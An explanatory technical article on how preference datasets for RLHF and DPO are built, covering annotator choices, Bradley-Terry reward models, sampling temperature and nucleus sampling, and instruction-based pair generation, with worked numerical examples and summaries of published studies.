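# Preference datasets built from model-generated answers and human labels

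## What a preference dataset contains and how it is used

A preference dataset records human choices between answers. Each record holds a prompt (the text or conversation that a model has to answer), two answers to it, and a label that marks the one a person preferred. Usually language models write the answers and people supply only the choices. Developers use these records late in a language model's development, when it can already write fluent text, to shift it towards the kind of answer that people choose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict human choices and developers then use its predictions to train the language model to write answers that people are likely to prefer.

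The method was first used with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of such choices was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Some 5,000 comparisons trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style, but models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because some annotators (the people who compare answers) judged accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their annotators more closely and released 64,832 comparisons.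 People preferred their small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the resulting models, InstructGPT, became the template for later chat assistants.

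### One record

In an invented example, someone asks what 350 °F is on a Celsius oven. Answer A is a single line that gives about 177 °C and suggests setting the dial between 175 and 180. Answer B opens with a friendly remark, lays out the conversion in two numbered steps (subtract 32, multiply by 0.6) and gives the result in bold, 191 °C. The correct multiplier is 5/9, or about 0.56, so B would leave the oven 14 degrees too hot. An annotator reads both quickly and picks B. The record now contains the question and a preference pair, which consists of B marked as chosen and A marked as rejected.

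Real records often contain more than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 records that the chip maker NVIDIA released openly. Each has a conversation, answers from two different models out of a pool of 17, and a label showing which answer is better and by how much. Annotators also had to give a reason in one or two sentences. Other projects collect rankings. Ouyang and colleagues showed each annotator between four and nine answers to a prompt. A full ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Developers discard most of this detail before training. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that they commonly reduce even graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected". He also points out that "chosen" marks only the better of the answers the annotator saw, which may both be right or both be wrong.

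### Tokens and probabilities

One model can supply both answers because its output is partly random. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; the model that Ziegler and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose that after "350 °F is about" the model gives "177" a probability of 60%, "180" 25% and "191" 5%. Most runs will produce a sensible temperature, and about one in twenty will produce B's mistake. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, comes up about once in 38,000 runs. Two long answers to the same prompt will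 therefore rarely match word for word. How much they differ depends on sampling settings such as temperature and truncation, which change the probabilities before each draw.

### Why people compare answers

Developers also have annotators write good answers for the model to imitate, usually at an earlier stage of training. But according to Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), a model trained this way also learns from the badly written answers and cannot surpass the most skilled annotator. When Meta's researchers checked 180 handwritten answers against the model's own, the model's were often just as good, and they moved their annotation effort to comparisons. People can judge things they could not produce themselves. For example, no contractor could have demonstrated the robot's backflip joint by joint, but anyone could see which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

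Annotators could instead score each answer separately, which also requires no writing. But in early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. In their tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one person may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5.

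For some tasks, a program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and developers now train directly on these automatic checks. Wang and colleagues give an engaging story as the opposite case, since no program can verify its pace or creativity. Human comparisons can still be wrong, even when the choice is easy. The annotator in the oven example chose the wrong answer because they could pick one without doing the arithmetic.

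### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, developers need a rule that connects them to numbers. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also underlies the ranking of chess players. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

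The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the chance that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which produces the token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

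loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Score of chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

A pair that the reward model orders wrongly produces a much larger loss than one it orders correctly, so the wrongly ordered pairs change the model most. If the model initially scores the terse, correct oven answer one point above the friendly, incorrect one that the labeler preferred, the loss on that record is 1.31, and training will raise the friendly answer's score relative to the terse one's.

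A reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to both answers' scores changes no prediction, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the same holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about an oven therefore can't be compared with a score of 3 for a poem. A better test of a reward model is how often it correctly predicts choices it was not trained on. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues were right 72.4% of the time for annotators whose labels were used in training and 69.6% for other annotators.

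Real choices don't always fit the Bradley-Terry model. People may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The model also implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap between two scores widens, but people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that when choices don't fit the model, training finds the closest set of Bradley-Terry predictions, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which answers are paired, as well as on how well people label them.

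### Training the language model

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model, which in this setting they call the policy, without asking anyone anything further. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels at all. The danger is that the policy drifts into kinds of text that no annotator ever compared, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed copy of its starting point, the reference model:

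reward = r(answer) − β log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty also discourages the policy from settling on a single type of answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same pairs and does without a separate reward model. They started from the fact that the best possible policy under the penalised reward has a known formula. Turned around, that formula expresses an answer's score through the policy itself: β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to one prompt that last term cancels. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

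loss = −log σ(β log ratio(chosen) − β log ratio(rejected))

Here "ratio" is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the change is larger for pairs the policy still orders wrongly. Training uses only the recorded pairs, so the policy doesn't generate any new answers. For the oven record, DPO would make 191 °C a more likely reply.

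### On-policy and off-policy answers

Preference data are on-policy if the answers came from the model that developers are training, and off-policy if they came from another model or an older version. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly refers to data from the latest version of the model. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models.

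The distinction matters because a reward model is reliable only for the sort of answers it has seen. As the policy improves, its answers change, and old comparisons cover them less well. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new ones from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat before each further round of training. Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect by training some policies with labels collected throughout training, and others only with labels on the original model's answers. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. For cheerful and descriptive story continuations, which were simple style tasks that needed few labels in any case, fresh labels made no real difference. Fresh labels seem to be worth collecting only for some tasks.

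The advantage of off-policy data is that they already exist. A team that downloads HelpSteer3-Preference gets answers from 17 models, probably none of them its own. Meta kept public datasets in its mixture and saw no harm from them. For DPO on pairs written by other models, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings it closer to whatever model wrote them. Even pairs that are on-policy at first become off-policy during DPO, because the policy changes while the recorded answers stay the same.

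### What the label leaves out

A label records which answer the annotator preferred, but not why. The annotator in the oven example may have liked the numbered steps or the friendly opening, or may have believed the wrong figure because it was in bold in answer B. The label would be the same in each case. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments, not ground truth, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

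A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so *From Weights to Words* (2026) proposes having annotators also explain their choices in ordinary language. However, what people say they value may not reliably predict how they rate answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) studied 1,396 people who first reported how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the text measures used as proxies for the seven qualities. These proxies are rough, so the result may understate how closely people followed their stated priorities, but it is still a reason not to treat an annotator's explanation as the cause of the choice.

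The wording of the two answers can rule out reasons for a vote that the annotator's explanation can't. If both oven answers had been written as numbered steps with a friendly opening and had differed only in temperature, the annotator could not have chosen the 191 °C answer for its formatting.

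## Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

When one model writes both answers in a preference pair, the sampling settings largely determine how much the two differ. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, while top-k and top-p exclude improbable tokens. Developers choose all three settings before generating the answers, and none of them changes the model.

### Temperature

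At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. Software turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, written T, divides every logit beforehand:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Changing T is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1, so T = 0.5 squares them and T = 2 takes their square roots. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Software treats T = 0 as greedy decoding, which always picks that token. At very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

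Temperature changes the odds between two tokens but not which one is more likely. In the oven example, "177" had a probability of 60% and "191" had 5%, so the correct figure was 12 times as likely as the wrong one. At T = 0.5 it would be 144 times as likely, and at T = 2 only about 3.5 times.

Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, proposes estimating the temperature setting from the finished text by finding the value that makes the text most probable under a given model. This might help with a downloaded dataset whose makers did not record their settings.

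### Top-k and top-p

Most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense at any given point. Each has a tiny probability, but together they can add up to a noticeable risk of choosing one at every step. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, give the usual reason for excluding them, which is that the model's smallest probabilities are mostly noise. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, divides their probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and samples from them. Top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, and rescales in the same way. Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma (2024), in *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs*, trace top-k to work on story generation by Fan and colleagues (2018), and nucleus sampling to Holtzman and colleagues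 (2020).

Suppose a model has written "The dog ran to the" and only five tokens can follow: "door" (probability 0.50), "gate" (0.25), "park" (0.15), "river" (0.07) and "piano" (0.03). The last column below gives the chance that two separate draws produce the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Setting | door | gate | park | river | piano | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
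| T = 1, no cut | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| T = 0.5, no cut | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.58 |
| T = 2, no cut | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| T = 1, top-k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

With top-p = 0.85, three words stay in, because "door" and "gate" total only 0.75 and adding "park" brings the total to 0.90. Two draws match almost as often with top-k = 2 as with T = 0.5, but top-k changes the probabilities differently. It removes "park" and makes "gate" more likely than before.

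Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, however probable the top one is. If "door" had a probability of 0.97, top-k = 2 would still allow the second most likely token to be sampled, while top-p = 0.85 would keep only "door". This may be why Furniturwala and colleagues found no trend when they varied k. They had two versions of Llama 3 continue real conversations and compared the replies with what people had written, using six automatic measures such as politeness and length. Values of p around 0.6 or 0.7 came closest to the human replies, though the differences were only a few per cent.

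### The order of the steps

Software usually applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, though some programs apply temperature last. The order makes no difference with top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but it does matter with top-p. In the example, the first three words total only 0.78 at T = 2, so a cut at p = 0.85 after temperature also keeps "river". At T = 0.5 the first two words already total 0.92, so the cut removes "park". If the cut came before temperature, the same three words would remain at every temperature.

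The effect is much larger with a real vocabulary. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. At T = 2 the top token's share falls to 9%, because the square root of a tiny probability is far larger than the probability itself, and there are 10,000 of them. A top-p = 0.9 cut would keep only the top token if applied before temperature, but would also keep nearly 9,000 of the unlikely tokens if applied after it. Top-k = 20 would leave the top token with about 98% in either order.

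A temperature therefore means little unless the other sampling settings are reported too. In the 2026 paper *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, researchers had a small model continue Shakespearean sonnets at several temperatures, 20 times each, and measured character overlap with the original. Results were worst at the lowest temperature, 0.5, peaked around 1.5, and became less stable at 2. The researchers also set top-p to 0.9, which they say kept very unlikely words out at 1.5. Overlap with Shakespeare is a poor measure of a reader's opinion, but the result shows that a temperature above 1 need not produce nonsense.

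### From one token to a whole answer

After two runs sample a different word, they draw later tokens from different probabilities, because each is continuing a different text. Once the oven answer contains "191", advice to set the dial just above 190 becomes the natural continuation, and a sentence about choosing between 175 and 180 becomes very unlikely. The answer can therefore be wrong even when every later token is sensible given the text before it.

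Most tokens in a real answer leave little room for choice. Suppose an answer has ten places where the choice is as open as in the dog example, and no choice anywhere else. Two answers would then match word for word about once in 250 attempts at T = 0.5, once in 47,000 at T = 1 and once in 1.4 million at T = 2. Most of these differences may not matter to a reader, such as "door" in place of "gate", but two answers may also differ in whether they answer the question at all.

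In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give evidence of how much an answer's opening matters. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, to score both the first 100 tokens and the full text of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81, partly because answers shorter than 100 tokens received the same score twice. They then had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write only the first two to eight tokens of an answer and let a smaller model finish it. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 for answers written entirely by the stronger model. In one example, the smaller model on its own declined to give the specific event requested in the prompt, but it described an event in detail when the answer opened with "A few years ago".

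Those openings came from another model, but sampling an unlikely token early in an answer can have the same effect. This is one way a single model can produce both a refusal and a full answer to the same prompt.

### What readers notice

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of how sampling settings affect readers. It introduced Scarecrow, an annotation method in which people mark faulty stretches of text and say what is wrong with each. GPT-3 was given the first sentence of each news article and continued it with a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. Ten trained annotators then marked the problems in each paragraph, choosing from ten kinds, including contradiction, repetition, bad arithmetic and drifting away from the opening sentence. Across all the models and the human-written articles, they marked more than 41,000 stretches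 of text in about 1,300 paragraphs.

The researchers compared 14 settings for GPT-3. They varied temperature between 0 and 1 with top-p at 0.96, and top-p between 0.4 and 0.96 with temperature at 1. With more randomness, GPT-3 strayed more from the opening sentence and repeated itself less. Repetition was the larger problem, so greedy decoding produced the most errors overall, even more than the much smaller GPT-2 XL produced with random sampling.

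They then ran the same settings with a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's logit each time that token has already appeared. The penalty reduced errors at every setting and reversed the overall trend, so that greedy decoding now gave the fewest marked errors, about as few as the human-written news. But when one of the researchers reread a sample of the marks, about 48% of those on GPT-3's best text were real errors, compared with 9% of those on the human text. The similar counts had therefore hidden a large difference in quality.

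For summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues tested a range of temperature and top-p settings and found that very low temperatures worked best. Their test was too small to show whether nucleus sampling was better or worse than a moderate temperature. A summary has to stay close to its source, so it gains less from variety than an invented continuation does, and a text of under 48 tokens has little room for the repetitive loops that spoiled the paragraphs GPT-3 wrote with greedy decoding. Both studies are old. GPT-3 in 2021 was a text predictor without chat training, and the best setting for a current assistant may be quite different.

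Stiennon and colleagues used T = 0 for their final evaluations, but they needed a higher temperature to build their dataset. In about 41% of the comparisons used to train their final reward model, both summaries came from the same model, which would have produced identical summaries at T = 0. They produced some of the other summaries with best-of-N sampling, drawing between 8 and 512 summaries at T = 0.7 and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

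### Pairs that are too alike, and pairs that one slip decides

The best setting for a single answer is therefore often a bad one for a pair. At a low temperature, the two answers may differ only in a synonym or the order of two clauses, so the annotator's choice is nearly random. Such pairs also add little to DPO training. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which are sums over tokens, so any opening the answers share cancels out. If the answers are identical, the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

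Answers sampled at a high temperature differ a lot, but often because one of them contains an odd word or a wrong number that was sampled by chance. The annotator correctly picks the other answer, but the label mostly teaches the model to avoid a mistake that it would rarely make at the temperature its users will get. If both answers contain mistakes, the annotator has to decide which is worse. Stiennon and colleagues found the lowest agreement on pairs of high-temperature summaries from one model.

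Sampling settings can also make training data slightly off-policy, even when the model being trained wrote the answers. DPO normally calculates an answer's probability at T = 1 with no truncation, so an answer drawn at another temperature, or with top-k or top-p, comes from a slightly different distribution.

### Two experiments from 2025

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, tested how the temperature of the rejected answer affects training. They used DPO to train the maths model Mathstral-7B on school-level maths problems. The chosen answer was always correct. The rejected answer was a reply to an unrelated prompt, a reply to a different maths problem, or a wrong answer drawn at either T = 1 or T = 0.7. The harder the rejected answer was to tell from a correct one, the more problems the trained model solved, and wrong answers drawn at T = 0.7 gave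 the best result. The model usually gives a high probability to mistakes that appear at a low temperature, so there is more to gain from correcting them.

In a second experiment, they trained two general chat models on pairs drawn at various temperatures. Lowering the temperature helped only down to about 1 for Mistral-7B and about 0.9 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Below a threshold that differed between models, repeated answers to a prompt were largely identical and could not form pairs. For their main results, which used ten candidates per prompt, they tried temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 1 for a base version of Mistral and 0.8 for the instruction-tuned version.

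Wang and colleagues report a finer comparison in *InCo-DPO*. For each prompt, Gemma 2 completed five answers that each began with four tokens from the stronger model. The answers with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores became the preference pair. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with those of a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 test prompts, with a correction for length.

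| Temperature | Average score | Gap between chosen and rejected | Closeness to the model's own predictions | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

The average score barely changed, so within this range raising the temperature spread the answers out without making them worse overall. The gap within each pair grew by about 9%, while the answers became less typical of the model. Wang and colleagues attribute the peak at 0.7 to a balance between these two effects. Their explanation fits the trade-off, but the evidence that the peak is at exactly 0.7 is weak. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, and the best and worst settings differ by only 1.8 points.

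These experiments used no human labels. Jin and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer for maths problems and a reward model for chat prompts, while Wang and colleagues used ArmoRM throughout. A reward model can consistently rank two answers whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point. Annotators would probably find many such pairs indistinguishable, so the best temperature for human labelling may well be higher than 0.7, though none of this work tests that directly.

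### Larger candidate sets

The number of candidates also affects the choice of temperature. Jin and colleagues found that lower temperatures gave the best chance of solving a maths problem in one attempt, while higher temperatures were better when the model had more than ten attempts. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports the same pattern on difficult problems. Some high-temperature settings did worse than a standard DPO model at first but overtook it as the number of attempts grew, because fewer of their attempts repeated each other. When the temperature was too high, the answers were so poor that extra attempts never compensated.

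*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) argues that mixing several temperatures usually adds little for repeated attempts at questions with a right answer. Questions much too hard for the number of attempts almost never get solved at any temperature. The questions where temperature matters most are of similar difficulty and tend to favour similar temperatures, so one value tuned for the number of attempts captures most of the benefit. Only the best attempt counts in these tasks, whereas a preference pair also needs a useful rejected answer, so mixing temperatures might still help when generating a candidate set for preference data.

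### What temperature cannot change

Training a model to give good answers tends to make it repeat itself across samples. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and recorded the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo3-7B, trained only to predict text, gave no digit a probability above 14%. The version trained to reason gave "3" a probability of 69%. Two samples from the base version would match about 11% of the time, compared with about 51% for the reasoning version.

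Changing the sampling settings did not remove such habits. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature of Qwen3 models from 0 to 2 and tried a wide range of top-p and top-k values, but the outputs kept failing statistical tests of randomness. At T = 2, the same digits were still overrepresented. Temperatures up to 10 didn't fix the problem either, and the models often failed to produce a readable answer. Digits are much simpler than essays, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise reports that temperature added noise to a model's stated preferences without changing their overall pattern.

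*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the loss of variety on questions that require several facts. A base model sampled at T = 0.7 produced answers with different scores in 45.4% of groups of three, compared with 10.8% after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers also trained a model with a method designed to preserve variety. They drew 30 answers each from this model and the GRPO model at temperatures up to 1.5, then compared the best ones. Higher temperatures raised both models' results by about 0.02 and left the gap between them at about 0.08. On a second set of questions, the gap shrank from 0.034 to 0.014. A team that collects new pairs after each round of training may therefore find that its candidates grow more alike, and a higher temperature may only partly restore the variety.

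### Sampling settings and the learned preference

Sampling settings can also change what a model learns even when the labels are perfectly accurate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the result of DPO depends on how developers sampled the answers, even with unlimited data, unless people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This agrees with Pukdee and colleagues' finding that training weights each pair of answers by how often it appears.

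Changing the sampling temperature can change the fitted scores even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose that people prefer answer X to Y 70% of the time, Y to Z 70% of the time, and Z to X 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are equal, because each answer wins half of its comparisons. Now suppose that a low temperature makes Z so rare that almost every pair contains X and Y. The scores then mostly reflect that one comparison, and X ends up about 0.85 points above Y.

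Sampling can also determine which prompts enter the dataset. *Macro* (2026) describes training models to rewrite a text so that a classifier's prediction changes. The researchers drew ten candidates per text at T = 1.1 and kept the text for DPO only if at least one candidate succeeded. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 changed the success rate by a few points at most, in no consistent direction, but steadily increased the number of distinct candidates. For the smallest Qwen model they used, the kept texts had an average of 8.1 distinct candidates out of ten, compared with 4.5 for the discarded texts. Pairs in such a dataset therefore come disproportionately from inputs for which the model already produced varied answers.

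Some developers now keep the temperature low and don't rely on random sampling to make the chosen and rejected answers differ. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses T = 0.2 and top-p = 0.9 for every answer, settings at which one model would mostly give the same answer each time. The chosen answers come from larger models and the rejected ones from smaller models, so the difference within each pair comes mainly from the models rather than from chance.

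## System prompts, several models and joint generation

Raising the temperature makes a model's unusual answers more frequent, but kinds of answers it almost never gives will usually stay rare. Developers who want the answers to a prompt to differ in approach, not only in wording, can change the instruction, take answers from several models, or have one model write all the candidates together.

### What a system prompt changes

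A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation that sets how the model should answer. It affects every draw because it precedes everything the model writes, and unlike temperature, it can change which token is most likely. For the oven question, an instruction to reply in one line would usually produce an answer like A, while an instruction to teach a beginner would favour numbered steps like those in B. Each answer would be typical under its own instruction, so neither would depend on the improbable tokens that a high temperature makes more likely.

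*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) varied both the model and the system prompt to get different answers to 63,967 prompts. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Each answer also had its own principle, a system-prompt instruction that stressed helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or following the request closely. The researchers wrote one principle for each quality and had GPT-4 write ten more. One answer might therefore come from a small model told to admit uncertainty, and another from GPT-4 told to be informative.

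GPT-4's scores, rather than these principles, determine which answer is better. After the answers were written, GPT-4 scored all four from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. The average scores differed between principles, which suggests that the instructions had an effect. But in any one pair the models differ, and the principles usually do too, so the scores can't show whether the model or the principle made one answer better.

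No person labelled the dataset, but three students compared 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. It did less well on reasoning questions, where the students' verdicts matched the correct answers worked out by an expert more closely than GPT-4's verdicts did.

### Instructions that supply the label

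In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) also used the instruction to set the label. They gave a model each prompt twice, once with a note that the reply should be harmless and once with a note that it should be harmful, and automatically labelled the answer to the "harmless" version as chosen. In one of their examples, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. The chosen answer calls this a bad idea and warns of the consequences, while the rejected one begins "By all means, please do". When the same model answered twice without these notes, both answers went along with the insult, and the model, acting as judge, gave one of them a 58% chance of being better.

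Yang and colleagues recommend that the two notes differ as much as possible in the quality of interest and as little as possible in wording. Any other difference can show up in the answers, and training would then reward it too. They accept that the model learns less about close decisions from pairs with an obvious winner.

They tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines. They generated pairs with the base models LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, then trained LLaMA-7B on them. They mainly compared the method with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model answers the same prompt twice and an AI judge picks the better answer. People then compared 200 pairs of outputs for each task, on a scale where 4.5 means a tie. With pairs from the 7B model, the contrasting notes scored 5.62 for harmlessness, 5.88 for helpfulness and 5.97 for outlines. With pairs from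 the 30B model, the scores were closer to a tie, at 4.71, 4.51 and 4.76.

The advantage may have shrunk because the larger model was a better judge. Yang and colleagues also kept the pairs from the contrasting notes but replaced the labels implied by the notes with labels chosen by the model that wrote the pairs. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred outputs from the model trained on the original labels 86% of the time for harmlessness. At 30B this fell to 55%, and for outlines GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the new labels 64% of the time.

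Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *Just Say What You Want* when they used a small model, Mistral-7B, to judge its own answers. It gave about 80% of them a four out of five, which made ranking them nearly impossible. They instead told the model to write one answer that deserved 10 out of 10 and another that deserved a lower score. The lower score was 3 in the first round of training, and they raised it in each of the next two so that the pairs became harder to tell apart.

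The training records contain the user's prompt and the two answers, but not the instructions. DPO therefore teaches the model to give its "10 out of 10" answer without being told to. Omitting the instructions also makes the data slightly off-policy, because the model would have answered the bare prompt differently.

The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by GPT-4, rose from 23.4% after the first round to 25.9% after the third. When the researchers kept the lower score at 3 throughout, the final win rate was 23.7%.

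Xu and colleagues describe the effect of the requested score with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | prompt, score) ∝ p(score | prompt, answer) × p(answer | prompt)

The instruction reweights the model's ordinary answers by how well each one fits the requested score. The proof that the chosen answers are better on average depends on the assumption that an answer fits best when the requested score equals its true quality, and fits less well as the gap between them grows. A small model that misjudges quality would violate this assumption.

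Even if the assumption holds, narrowing the gap produces more wrong labels. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 9, 6 and 3 and ordinary probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the fit is exp(−0.1 × (quality − score)²). The table shows the results when the chosen answer comes from a request for a 10.

| Score requested for the rejected answer | Chosen answer is better | Both are equally good | Chosen answer is worse |
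|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 23% | under 1% |
| 7 | 51% | 41% | 8% |

### What goes unnoticed without a human check

In *RLCD*, Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 pairs that people had already labelled. For helpfulness, the models matched the human labels 64% of the time with training data from the 7B model and 67% with data from the 30B model. For harmlessness, they matched only 52% and 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The RLAIF reward models matched 36% and 46%. The test answers came from other models, which may explain part of the low agreement on harmlessness, but the reward models had clearly learned little of what people meant by harmless.

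Individual pairs can also be ranked in the wrong order. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that sampling is random and that models follow instructions imperfectly, so the better prompt may produce the worse answer. It therefore has the same model score both answers, again using a pair of contrasting prompts. This can catch errors caused by random sampling, but probably not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

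Xu and colleagues checked their pairs with a publicly available reward model and found that answers written for higher requested scores received higher scores on average. But an average doesn't show how many pairs were reversed, and a reward model may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answers.

Random errors in the labels partly cancel out over thousands of records, but errors that all point the same way do not. For example, an instruction to write a perfect answer could consistently make a model sound more confident, and every record would then label the more confident answer as better. When Xu and colleagues instructed a model to write an answer with a perfect score, it sometimes began with phrases like "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", a side effect that was easy to notice. They removed these answers from the training data with an automatic text search, but a search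 can find only the patterns that someone has thought of.

In the oven example, a request for a perfect answer could easily produce the friendly but wrong answer B, and a request for a 3 could produce the correct single line. The record would then mark 191 °C as chosen although nobody had preferred it. Developers can avoid this by using contrasting instructions only to generate the answers and having annotators who haven't seen the instructions pick the better one. This costs as much as any other human labelling, but it also lets developers measure how often the instructions fail.

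### Answers from several models

Two models can give quite different answers to a prompt even if each one gives nearly the same answer every time. To make the two answers in each pair more diverse, Meta sampled them from two variants of its own model when it built Llama 2-Chat, and also varied the temperature. Variants of one model stay close to the policy, so the comparisons remain useful for training it, but they also share much of their training and probably many of their tendencies.

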